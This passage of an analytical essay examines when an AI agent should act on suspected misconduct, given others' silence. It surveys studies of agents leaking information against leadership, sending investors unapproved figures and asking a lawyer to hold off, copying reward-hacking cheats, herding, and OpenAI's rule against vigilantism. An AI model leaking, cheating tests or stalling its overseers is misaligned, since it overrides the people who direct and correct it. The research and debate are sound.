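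Press coverage focused on the leader Atlas had overruled, who was the simulated Dario Amodei. Anthropic's post didn't mention this, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reported it from the transcripts. Aengus Lynch told the Bureau that the agent's motives may have been ethical, but asked who was accountable for a leak nobody had told it to arrange. Maury Shenk, who runs Ordinary Wisdom, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that this one doesn't reliably predict what Claude would do in a real workplace.

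### A lawyer who had not finished

Part of the agent's mistake in the dissolving startup was that it overlooked others who were dealing with the problem. The founder wanted to tell investors that they would share $180,000. The lawyer had written that she would recalculate the sum from the bank statements and closing-down records. One investor had also questioned the figure because he or she expected about $215,000.

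The lawyer was still checking the sum and hadn't decided against warning the investors, so her silence was no evidence that the founder's $35,000 transfer was proper. Her review did make a warning from the agent less necessary, because she was competent, had access to the bank statements and might well find the missing money. In one run, after Gemini 3 Flash had sent investors the unapproved figure, the lawyer was furious and planned to call in outside counsel. The agent, writing from the founder's account, asked her to hold off until his flight had landed.

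An agent that considered only whether anybody had warned the investors would have missed all of this. It could have sent the lawyer a question through the founder, or stopped work until she had approved the sum. The GPT-5.5 agent that warned the investors had already given the lawyer facts from the founder's files, but didn't wait to see what she would do with them.

### What the simulations did not vary

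None of these results shows how much weight the models gave to the overseers' restraint. Lynch and colleagues did not run a version of the lab-leaking scenario in which the leadership had never seen the older results, or one in which it explained why those results didn't matter. A model that leaks in 3 of 20 runs might be ignoring the leadership's judgement, or it might be giving that judgement a lot of weight, if it would have leaked in 12 runs without it. Comparing the two scenarios doesn't show which is true, because they also differ in their stakes and in how easily the team could undo the agent's action.

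Researchers could find out by adapting another experiment from the same study. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label the same transcripts and changed only what they told the judges about how the labels would be used. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time under one version and 3% under the opposite one. A test of restraint could keep the evidence of wrongdoing the same and change only the sentence about who has already seen it.

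## Why many silent peers may count as few

A company may have many AI agents working on its accounts, so the agent that finds the payment may not be the first to see it. Suppose nine other agents have examined it and none has alerted anyone. If each judged it independently, with the same chances of raising the alarm as the managers had (50% if an alarm is warranted and 5% if it is not), their silence would lower the agent's confidence from 80% to about 1%. In a company that runs hundreds of agents, this reasoning would rule out almost every intervention.

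The calculation fails if the nine judgements depend on one another. The agents may share training that leads them all to the same mistake, the later ones may have copied the earlier ones, or all nine may have been waiting for somebody else to deal with the payment.

### Common training

Judges with the same blind spots add less information than their number suggests. Let r be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each judgement has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent judgements has a variance of σ²/n. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. The n judges are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, their effective number:

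n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved.

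*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less correlation among weaker models. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, served as ten judges picking the better of two answers. With a correlation of 0.21, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers also tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). These were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

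The table uses these figures to discount silent peers in the accounts case. It raises the likelihood ratio for one silent peer to the power of the effective number.

| Silent peers | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Agent's confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 independent agents | 0 | 9 | 1% |
| 10, as correlated as Hossain and colleagues' small models | 0.21 | 3.5 | 30% |
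| 9, as correlated as Kohli's judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 1,000, as correlated as Kohli's judges | 0.39 | 2.6 | 44% |
| 3, as correlated as the leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Any number that always agree | 1 | 1 | 68% |

This method is rough because the formula is for averages, while silence is a yes-or-no outcome. But a more exact model, in which the nine agents share a single judgement 39% of the time and otherwise judge independently, gives almost the same answer. The agent's confidence falls to 51%, compared with 50% in the table. The same discount applies when peers agree that the agent should intervene, so nine agents that all favour an alert would also count as about two.

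Judges with a low effective number can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, and their three leading models reached 93% by majority vote although their effective number was only 1.4. An average correlation can also obscure a small group of judges that share a weakness. The measured correlation may then fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

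Models from different companies may not be much more independent than models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

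Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently and at random. An applicant might mistake 20 rejections for 20 separate judgments, and an agent might make the same mistake about 20 silent peers.

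None of these tasks required a model to decide whether to intervene. The closest is a second dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, which developers built for safety training. On it, the three leading models were less accurate, at 71%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Correlations on moral decisions could be higher still, because developers train their models to behave consistently on such questions. They could also be lower, because small differences in wording might tip a close decision.

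When the silent peers are copies of an agent's own model, their silence is evidence of what the model usually concludes, but little evidence of whether the model is right. In the training experiment that Lynch and colleagues simulated, Claude Opus 4.7 interfered in 2 of 20 runs. If the agent in one of those two runs had known that 18 copies with the same evidence had held back, it would have had good reason to think its decision was a chance variation. It could not have concluded that the other 18 were right, because they might all have made the same mistake.

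Training can also remove the peers' own judgement. Suppose the accounts agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the developer trained all nine peers never to contact outsiders, and that they judge independently if it didn't. Their silence then lowers the agent's confidence only from 80% to 79%. The developer's decision may still deserve weight, since the developer may have seen many models report harmless conduct. But the developer made one judgement about reporting in general, without seeing this payment, so the agent should count it once rather than nine times.

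### Imitation

Peers with different training can still end up sharing a single opinion if each can see what the earlier ones decided. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how this happens even when everyone is rational. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose agents examine the payment one after another, and each recommends reporting it or leaving it. Reporting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each agent forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Agents can see earlier recommendations but not the reasons for them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own impression.

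The first two agents recommend leaving the payment alone. The third has the impression that somebody should report it. Each of the first two recommendations multiplies the odds in favour of reporting by 3/7, and the third agent's own impression multiplies them by 7/3, which leaves odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of 30%. It therefore also recommends leaving the payment alone. It would have done the same with the opposite impression, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its recommendation and is in the same position as the third, as is every agent after it.

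*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition for a choice to reveal what an agent thinks. Let b be the probability that a conclusion is right, judged only from the earlier choices, and let q be the accuracy of the next agent's impression. That agent's choice reveals its impression only while b is between 1 − q and q. In the example, q is 70% and b is 84% after two matching recommendations, so the group stops learning.

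The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is easy to work out by taking the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair have the right impression with a probability of 49% and both have the wrong one with a probability of 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, their recommendations cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%.

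When agents see each other's recommendations before making their own, the group is wrong less often than the 30% error rate of one agent alone, but adding more agents would not lower the group's error rate further. If 15 agents instead recorded their recommendations without seeing the others', the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time.

An agent that finds 12 recommendations to leave the payment alone may be looking at two judgements and ten copies. If it starts at 80% confidence, two independent judgements of this quality should lower that to 42%, while twelve independent ones would lower it almost to zero.

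The result changes if the agents can send the alert themselves, because one alert settles the matter and an agent only has a decision to make if everyone before it stayed silent. The first agent sends the alert if its impression is favourable. If the first stays silent and the second has a favourable impression, the second's evidence is evenly balanced, so it also acts. If both stay silent, all later agents stay silent too, whatever their own impressions. The group sends a bad alert 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) and misses a good one 9% of the time (0.3²), however many agents there are. If 15 agents acted on their own impressions without seeing one another, they would send a bad alert 99.5% of the time. The cascade of silence limits the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes the silence of the third and later agents worthless as evidence.

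### Do AI agents copy one another?

Language models often follow a visible majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), an early benchmark, tested 11 models, now several generations old, on 3,299 reasoning questions. Before the model answered, six other agents gave the same wrong answer. Averaged over the five main models, this turned 23.5% of previously right answers into wrong ones. When the six had been right in earlier rounds, the figure rose to 31.3%.

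The design of such experiments may explain some of this effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises a similar study in which the model was told how many agents had chosen each answer. Leading models recognise this as a classic psychology experiment and may adjust their behaviour. When the model instead had to work out the others' opinions from a real discussion, the herd effect shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished.

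In later experiments, the agents generated the majority themselves. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known study in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. They used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked independently, while others could see how many recommendations each song had received so far.

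Seeing the counts shifted the agents' choices away from those that agents of the same model had made independently. The average shift was about nine times as large as in the human study when the agents saw only the counts, and about four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity. This comparison is loose because the human participants listened to real songs and downloaded them. In 12 of the 13 models, even without sorting, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later recommendations better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. Reasoning models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted.

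*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) covers opinions that are closer to moral judgements than a taste in songs is. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social, such as rehabilitative or punitive justice. In the main simulations, 50 copies of a model each held one of the two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked a copy at random, showed it all the other copies' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

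One formula described nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The chance that an agent picks the first is

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If everyone else holds the second, it picks the first only 4% of the time. A group that starts out united behind the second opinion will therefore stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting a view that most of them would have rejected in an evenly split group. With this value of β, the group escapes only if the leaning is stronger than about 0.27.

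More than 60% of the opinion pairs could get stuck in this way for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. In one simulation with Gemma, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 and later removed them. The 50 kept the opinion the 35 had brought.

This mechanism could lead a group of agents to keep ignoring a suspicious payment because each sees the others ignoring it, even though most would report it if the group were evenly split. But the agents in this study had no case to examine or arguments to weigh, and the researchers ran them with little or no reasoning. Given what Hashemi and colleagues found about reasoning models, agents that study a ledger first may be harder to sway.

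Developers could test how their own agents' readiness to report a theft changes as the number of silent peers rises from zero to ten. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test with agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Measuring a single agent was enough to predict how far a post would spread, as long as the measurements included how the agent responded to the number of contacts who had shared it.

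### Cheating that spreads, and restraint that does not

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when peers break a rule rather than hold back. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

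Agents working alone seldom cheated. When agents saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

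These agents may have copied cheats for reasons other than deference to their peers' judgement. An accepted cheat shows them that the system tolerates cheating, and it also gives them working code. Vaid considers both explanations, and the copying of rejected cheats fits the second. In the accounts case, an agent that finds earlier suspicious payments marked as processed might similarly take the mark as permission, although the mark may mean only that an automatic check found the invoice number in the right place.

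In one experiment, seeing others' restraint did not encourage agents to follow the rule. About 14% cheated after seeing the work of six teammates that had all followed the rule and failed the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. When an honest agent left a note in the record explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

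Warnings in the team chat worked much better, as long as the system had not yet accepted the cheat. A message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after a planted agent first cheated, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents kept quiet, and 12% where they posted warnings.

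Unexplained restraint is therefore easy to misread. Agents that saw their teammates fail could have inferred that the test was faulty and that the rule still applied, but some apparently learned only that honest code does not pass. The accounts agent might make the opposite mistake and assume that its peers made a considered judgement when they did not.

### Waiting for somebody else

People in groups also fail to act for reasons unrelated to their view of the case. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in a questionnaire in a room and let smoke in through a vent. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a participant sat with two people working for the researchers who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. When three participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38% of the groups.

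An observer who knew only how people behave alone would expect a group of three to leave real smoke unreported less than 2% of the time, but this happened 62% of the time. The observer would therefore take the group's calm as strong evidence that nothing was wrong, when it was very weak evidence.

Psychologists give two main explanations for such results. In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because others could do it. This can happen even when people only know that others are present. In pluralistic ignorance, which requires people to see one another, each person is privately worried but hides it, and assumes from the others' calm that the others are not worried. An outsider will be mistaken in both cases to treat the group's silence as its judgment, and in pluralistic ignorance every member may privately believe that something is wrong.

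Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model another reason, fear of disapproval. Suppose a witness thinks any given person has a 12% chance of disapproving of an intervention, and that embarrassment hurts twice as much as approval pleases. The witness will act only if the chance that at least one person disapproves is below a third. With three people to worry about, the chance is 32%, so the witness acts. With four it is 40%, so the witness does nothing. In this example, the size of the group doesn't change how appropriate anyone thinks the intervention is.

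Ng and Clifton report that the bystander effect shrinks or even reverses when the danger is clear and witnesses can help. It is most common when the situation is ambiguous and nobody is in physical danger. An odd payment in a ledger fits that description, so silence from managers who could have discussed it with one another is weaker evidence than their silence about a fire would be.

### Do AI agents wait?

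In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the effect. In 22,500 trials, a model had to follow a chain of three facts through a cluttered system log to find the right identification number. The prompt always included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In some trials, the researchers also falsely told the model that other AI systems would check its answer.

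Adding one auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set of texts, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Accuracy fell more widely when the researchers told the model that two auditors had agreed on the wrong number. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one set of texts and to 43% on another. Gemini's fell to 59% at worst, and Claude's did not change.

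Despite its title, the study is mainly evidence of conformity. Whenever there were two or more auditors, the prompt also said that they agreed, so the results don't show whether more silent auditors would make a model try less hard. The study does show why an agent's final action can be a poor guide to what it worked out. In one set of trials with two auditors, GPT-5.4's written reasoning cited most of the facts needed for the right number, but its answers were right only 23% of the time.

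*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of diffusion of responsibility. In its main task, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers told the models that a missed case would be fatal and asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to trade for lower costs. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, each responsible for part of the program. They ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

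The teams struck a less safe balance than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Across the models, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

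That figure comes from a statistical comparison of runs, so it doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the gap. The explanation also worked less well in a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, but differences in testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

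The eight coders in the sepsis task resemble the silent peers in the accounts case. In many runs, no coder had tested the complete program, so none had judged whether it was safe. An outsider might still conclude that it was safe because eight capable agents had access to all of it and none had objected. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that exceeds its role can do harm. Each coder's restraint therefore reflected, at most, a judgement about its own job.

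Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task, and having them review one another's work did not either. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. A similar arrangement helped when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

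### Finding out how the silence came about

An agent can often check whether its peers judged separately. Logs may record which model each peer runs on, what instructions it had and which documents it opened. Nine agents that read the same faulty summary of the ledger share one error, even if they run on different models. An agent that also opened the bank statements adds new evidence.

Timestamps can show whether the peers could have seen one another's choices. The first few to examine the payment could not have been copying a large group, so their decisions deserve the most weight. A peer that arrived after several others had marked the payment as processed may have relied on the mark without examining the payment. If that peer left notes, the agent can check whether it considered the payment or only cited the earlier decisions.

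The task list may show whether anyone was responsible for the question. If nobody was, each peer may have assumed that suspicious payments were somebody else's job, and their silence should barely lower the agent's confidence. Some peers may also have had a narrow task, such as matching invoice numbers, that gave them no reason to ask whether the payment was honest.

These checks can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the agent finds that four of its nine peers had instructions not to contact outsiders, and that three more opened the file only after others had marked the payment as processed. If it gives those seven no weight, the remaining two, with a correlation of 0.39, count as about 1.4 independent judgements. The agent's confidence then falls from 80% to 61%, rather than to the 1% it would reach by counting all nine as independent.

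One peer with clear responsibility could matter more than all nine. Suppose the company had asked a tenth peer to check every payment to a director, and that peer's notes show that it examined this one and decided to take no action. If it would have reported a theft 90% of the time and an innocent payment 5% of the time, its silence would lower the agent's confidence that the payment was theft from 80% to 30%.

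## Other remedies: asking, voting and following existing rules

Logs and timestamps may show why other AI agents stayed silent, but people leave fewer of these records. The simplest way to learn why the managers left the payment alone is to ask them. Bostrom and colleagues treat such deliberation as the first defence against the unilateralist's curse.

### Asking why nobody has acted

Asking about the transfer is an ordinary part of the accounts agent's task, not an intervention, because it can't close the books without knowing what each payment was for. It can attach the ledger entry, point out that there is no invoice, and ask whether anybody has already looked into it. Even a short reply may tell it more than it could learn by estimating what three people who said nothing probably think.

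Asking is risky when the person who answers may be involved. In an earlier example, the agent thought that if the payment was theft, there was a 30% chance that all three managers were in on it, and their silence left it 64% confident of theft. But their silence also makes complicity more likely, because complicit managers always keep quiet, while honest managers who have seen a theft seldom all do. The chance that the managers are complicit is now about 50%, and the chance that the director stole the money without their help is only about 15%. If the managers are complicit, any of them could delete the records once the agent asks about the payment. An outside auditor, or a manager who joined after the payment, would be safer to ask.

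*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI agents that work inside AI companies, describes an agent that looks through its user's earlier conversations and finds three worrying requests. The user had asked it to leave a known test failure out of an incident report, to soften a published description of a model's dangerous behaviour, and to prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradicted the company's own data. The essay recommends that the agent not tell the user about its suspicions, finish the current task if it is legitimate, and record the evidence where reviewers can read it but the user can't.

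Sometimes asking others would spread dangerous information. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who, while working on a vaccine, accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. If they consulted every laboratory that might make the same discovery, they would spread the knowledge they were deciding whether to release. The accounts agent would have a milder version of this problem if it asked the shareholders whether they wanted to know about a suspicious payment.

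Discussion also takes time, and people who have heard all the evidence may still disagree. An agent that asks about everything will soon get worse answers, because it learns nothing from users who approve requests automatically. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to do this.

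### Rules, votes and arbitrary deciders

When discussion is impossible or settles nothing, Bostrom and colleagues suggest norms that govern what people do and leave their beliefs alone:

- Follow existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone followed them.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it.
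- Act only if you judge that such a vote would favour acting.
- Leave the decision to an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest.

Existing institutions are often the easiest of these remedies to use, because people already accept them. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused, after some people worried that two studies could help in making biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have made it harder for a single editor to publish something the others would have withheld. Where no suitable institution exists, people can delay acting while they create one. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference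 the following February.

For the accounts agent, the institutions might be the annual audit and the company's policy on reporting misconduct. These can fail if the procedure is biased, for example because every report goes to the director, or if several institutions have different rules. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each nation follows its own law on a project that affects the whole world, the nation that has the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. The same could happen if a company used agents from five developers, each with its own policy on alerting outsiders. The most permissive developer's policy would then determine how often false alarms occurred.

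A majority vote follows the median opinion, so one extreme estimate can't determine the result. It can also reduce bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

An agent can act on a predicted vote without communicating, but it needs to know something about the others. Suppose it knows only its own estimate, which is favourable. Its best guess is that the others' estimates are probably favourable too, so it will predict a majority for acting and go ahead. If every agent does this, they are all acting on their own estimates again and the curse returns in full. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help even when predictions are poor, but only if the most optimistic members realise that they are unusually optimistic. One way they can find out is from others' restraint. If an agent knows that three managers examined the payment and left it alone, it can predict that it would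 lose a vote by three to one.

Bostrom and colleagues plot how well several of these methods do in a group of five for steps of different true value. The table gives some of these results, calculated from the same model. The last column is the average over all possible steps, assuming, as in their example of thresholds, that true values follow a standard normal distribution.

| How five agents decide | Expected result of a harmful step (V* = −1) | Expected result of a beneficial step (V* = +1) | Average over all steps |
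|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary member decides | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | −0.08 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| The majority decides | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| All pool their estimates | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Someone who knows the true value decides | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Voting does almost as well as a full exchange of information. Letting an arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, does better than letting five agents act freely but clearly worse than a vote. Bostrom and colleagues are perhaps generous when they describe its average result as close to those of the methods that require communication. They also doubt that many people would accept such a rule, which gives the group no protection if the tallest member has poor judgement.

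All these figures assume that the agents make independent errors. If the five agents were copies that always made the same mistake, a vote would score 0.28, the same as letting one of them decide. The higher threshold would score only about 0.2, because it would make the group miss more than half of the steps worth +1 while guarding against separate mistakes that the copies don't make.

### Who gets a vote

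Bostrom and colleagues describe voting norms that give a vote to everyone able to take the step. They defend this choice mainly as practical, since such people are often easy to identify, and leave open whether it is right.

There are reasons to let people vote even if they couldn't carry out the project themselves. If two of three capable agents favour a project but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it, a vote of two to one seems a poor justification for going ahead. A vote among capable agents may also be skewed in the project's favour, because some people decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never developed the means to carry it out.

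There is also a case for denying a vote to some who are able to act. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead with its plan whatever the result. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair, because it would influence what the others do while remaining free to do as it likes. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept the results of such votes.

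They don't discuss AI, but each of these problems has a counterpart when some of the voters are AI agents. If ten copies of one model vote to alert the shareholders and three managers vote against, the copies win by ten to three. If the copies' judgements are all the same, they have contributed only one opinion, and giving the model a single vote would change the result to three to one against. Giving every copy a vote would also let anyone who can start more copies win any vote.

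Developers' rules also skew the vote. A developer that thinks agents should never contact outsiders will make its agents unable to do so. If only agents able to send an alert can vote, that developer's opinion is not counted, and the remaining voters come from developers that were already more favourable to alerts.

It is less clear whether overseers should get a vote. The managers' votes might count because they have context and will answer for the result, but they may be complicit, and a guilty manager resembles the nation that won't abide by the outcome. Overseers also have authority over the agent. If agents could outvote them and then act, the overseers would lose that control, so a vote among agents is better suited to deciding what to recommend.

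The people affected include the shareholders, the employees and the director. The agent can't poll the shareholders without telling them about the payment, so it has to imagine their votes. It could easily assume that they would all want to know, when some might prefer a quiet investigation to a panic at the bank. The imagined result can also depend heavily on whom the agent includes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, for example, that counting outsiders might have permitted Ellsberg's leak.

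### OpenAI's rule against enforcing morality

A developer can settle most of this in advance by forbidding intervention. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed goals that its models must never adopt, including making money for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, and enforcing laws or morality (for example, through whistleblowing or vigilantism). The rule was at the root level, so no user, developer or system message could override it. Its section dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

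Other passages restricted less dramatic actions. A model had to stay within the scope of action agreed with the user and seek approval for anything beyond it, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. It could advise a user who was having trouble with a colleague, but it was not to message the colleague on its own initiative. It was also not to take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless told to.

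The model could still object, which OpenAI compared to a conscientious employee politely pushing back but respecting the user's final decision. OpenAI's own automated systems look for misuse, and the company may refer a case to the police after human review if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The rule therefore gives the decision to a single body, much as the tallest-decides norm does, but OpenAI's reviewers can investigate a case and are accountable for the result.

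In March 2026, OpenAI said it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The worry is about scale as well as error, since one company's moral opinions would decide cases in many workplaces at once.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since that wording. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged." He welcomed a new section under which models should flag compromised oversight and any disagreement with decisions.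 He also noted a new statement that models should not get around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action, which seems to cover an agent that coaches a colleague to leak information it may not leak itself.

### Reporting channels for AI agents

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes nearly the opposite for AI companies. It recommends giving AI agents a channel for reporting misconduct and training them to use it. As agents take over more of the research, they will be reading the files anyway, while employees may no longer see enough detail to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules. Employees also risk their careers if they speak up.

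It offers draft wording for a company's internal rules. An agent deciding whether to investigate and report should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether an employee might know something it doesn't, whether it can investigate without alerting the suspect, and how long investigating would take it away from its task.

In the essay's main example, an agent monitoring AI use notices that somebody has changed a safety test so that it skips three cases. The only explanation is a note, "remove flaky tests," meaning tests that pass or fail unpredictably. The change could be an attempt to hide a model's failures. The agent checks the history and finds that two senior engineers approved it. It also finds a record of the unreliable tests and confirms that better ones have replaced them. It files no report but keeps a note of what it checked.

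The engineers' approval was an informed decision, so it is much better evidence than the managers' silence. The agent is still right to check further. Suppose it is 30% confident that the change is sabotage, and that two senior engineers would approve 90% of legitimate changes and 30% of malicious ones, through carelessness or complicity. Their approval lowers its confidence to 12.5%. If it would find improved replacements for 80% of legitimate changes but only 5% of malicious ones, finding them lowers its confidence further, to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how checking the facts can provide stronger evidence than the approval of two engineers.

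Checking first also protects the people who read the reports from false alarms. Suppose agents at a company see 10,000 odd events in a month, ten of which involve misconduct. If they report 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers receive nine correct reports and about 100 false alarms. If a few minutes of checking cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about half of the reports are correct. The essay acknowledges that false alarms could drown out real ones, and calls for tests of how reliable such agents are before anyone relies heavily on their reports.

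A reporting channel lets any agent file a report but leaves reviewers to decide what follows. If one agent overestimates the case for acting, the reviewers lose some time, but that error doesn't by itself expose an innocent person to the police or the press.

The proposal has drawbacks. If agents keep evidence and reasoning where suspects can't see it, a badly behaved model could use the same space to scheme, so the essay recommends giving automated monitors access. Dishonest employees could also plant evidence against colleagues or sabotage the channel. The essay leaves open when an agent should use an external channel, and whether it should contact the police if no authorised channel works. OpenAI's 2025 rule would not allow an agent to contact the police even then.

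The disagreement over authorised channels is narrower. If a company instructs its agents to report misconduct to a compliance team, reporting is part of their job and not an intervention in the sense used here. The 2025 Model Spec bars models from enforcing morality as a goal of their own, but a model that files a report because a developer told it to is arguably not doing that.

### What restraint still tells an agent under a flat rule

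An agent that can't intervene doesn't need to ask whether intervening is justified given others' restraint. But it still has to decide whether to raise a concern with its user or through a reporting channel, and the managers' silence is relevant to that decision.

An agent needs much less confidence to justify asking a question than emailing every shareholder. If an unnecessary query does a twentieth as much harm as a justified one does good, the agent should send it whenever its confidence is above about 5%. In the first calculation, the silence of three managers who had examined the records lowered its confidence from 80% to 37%, which ruled out the email but leaves a strong case for a query. Only something like the silence of nine truly independent colleagues, which lowered its confidence to 1%, would justify saying nothing.

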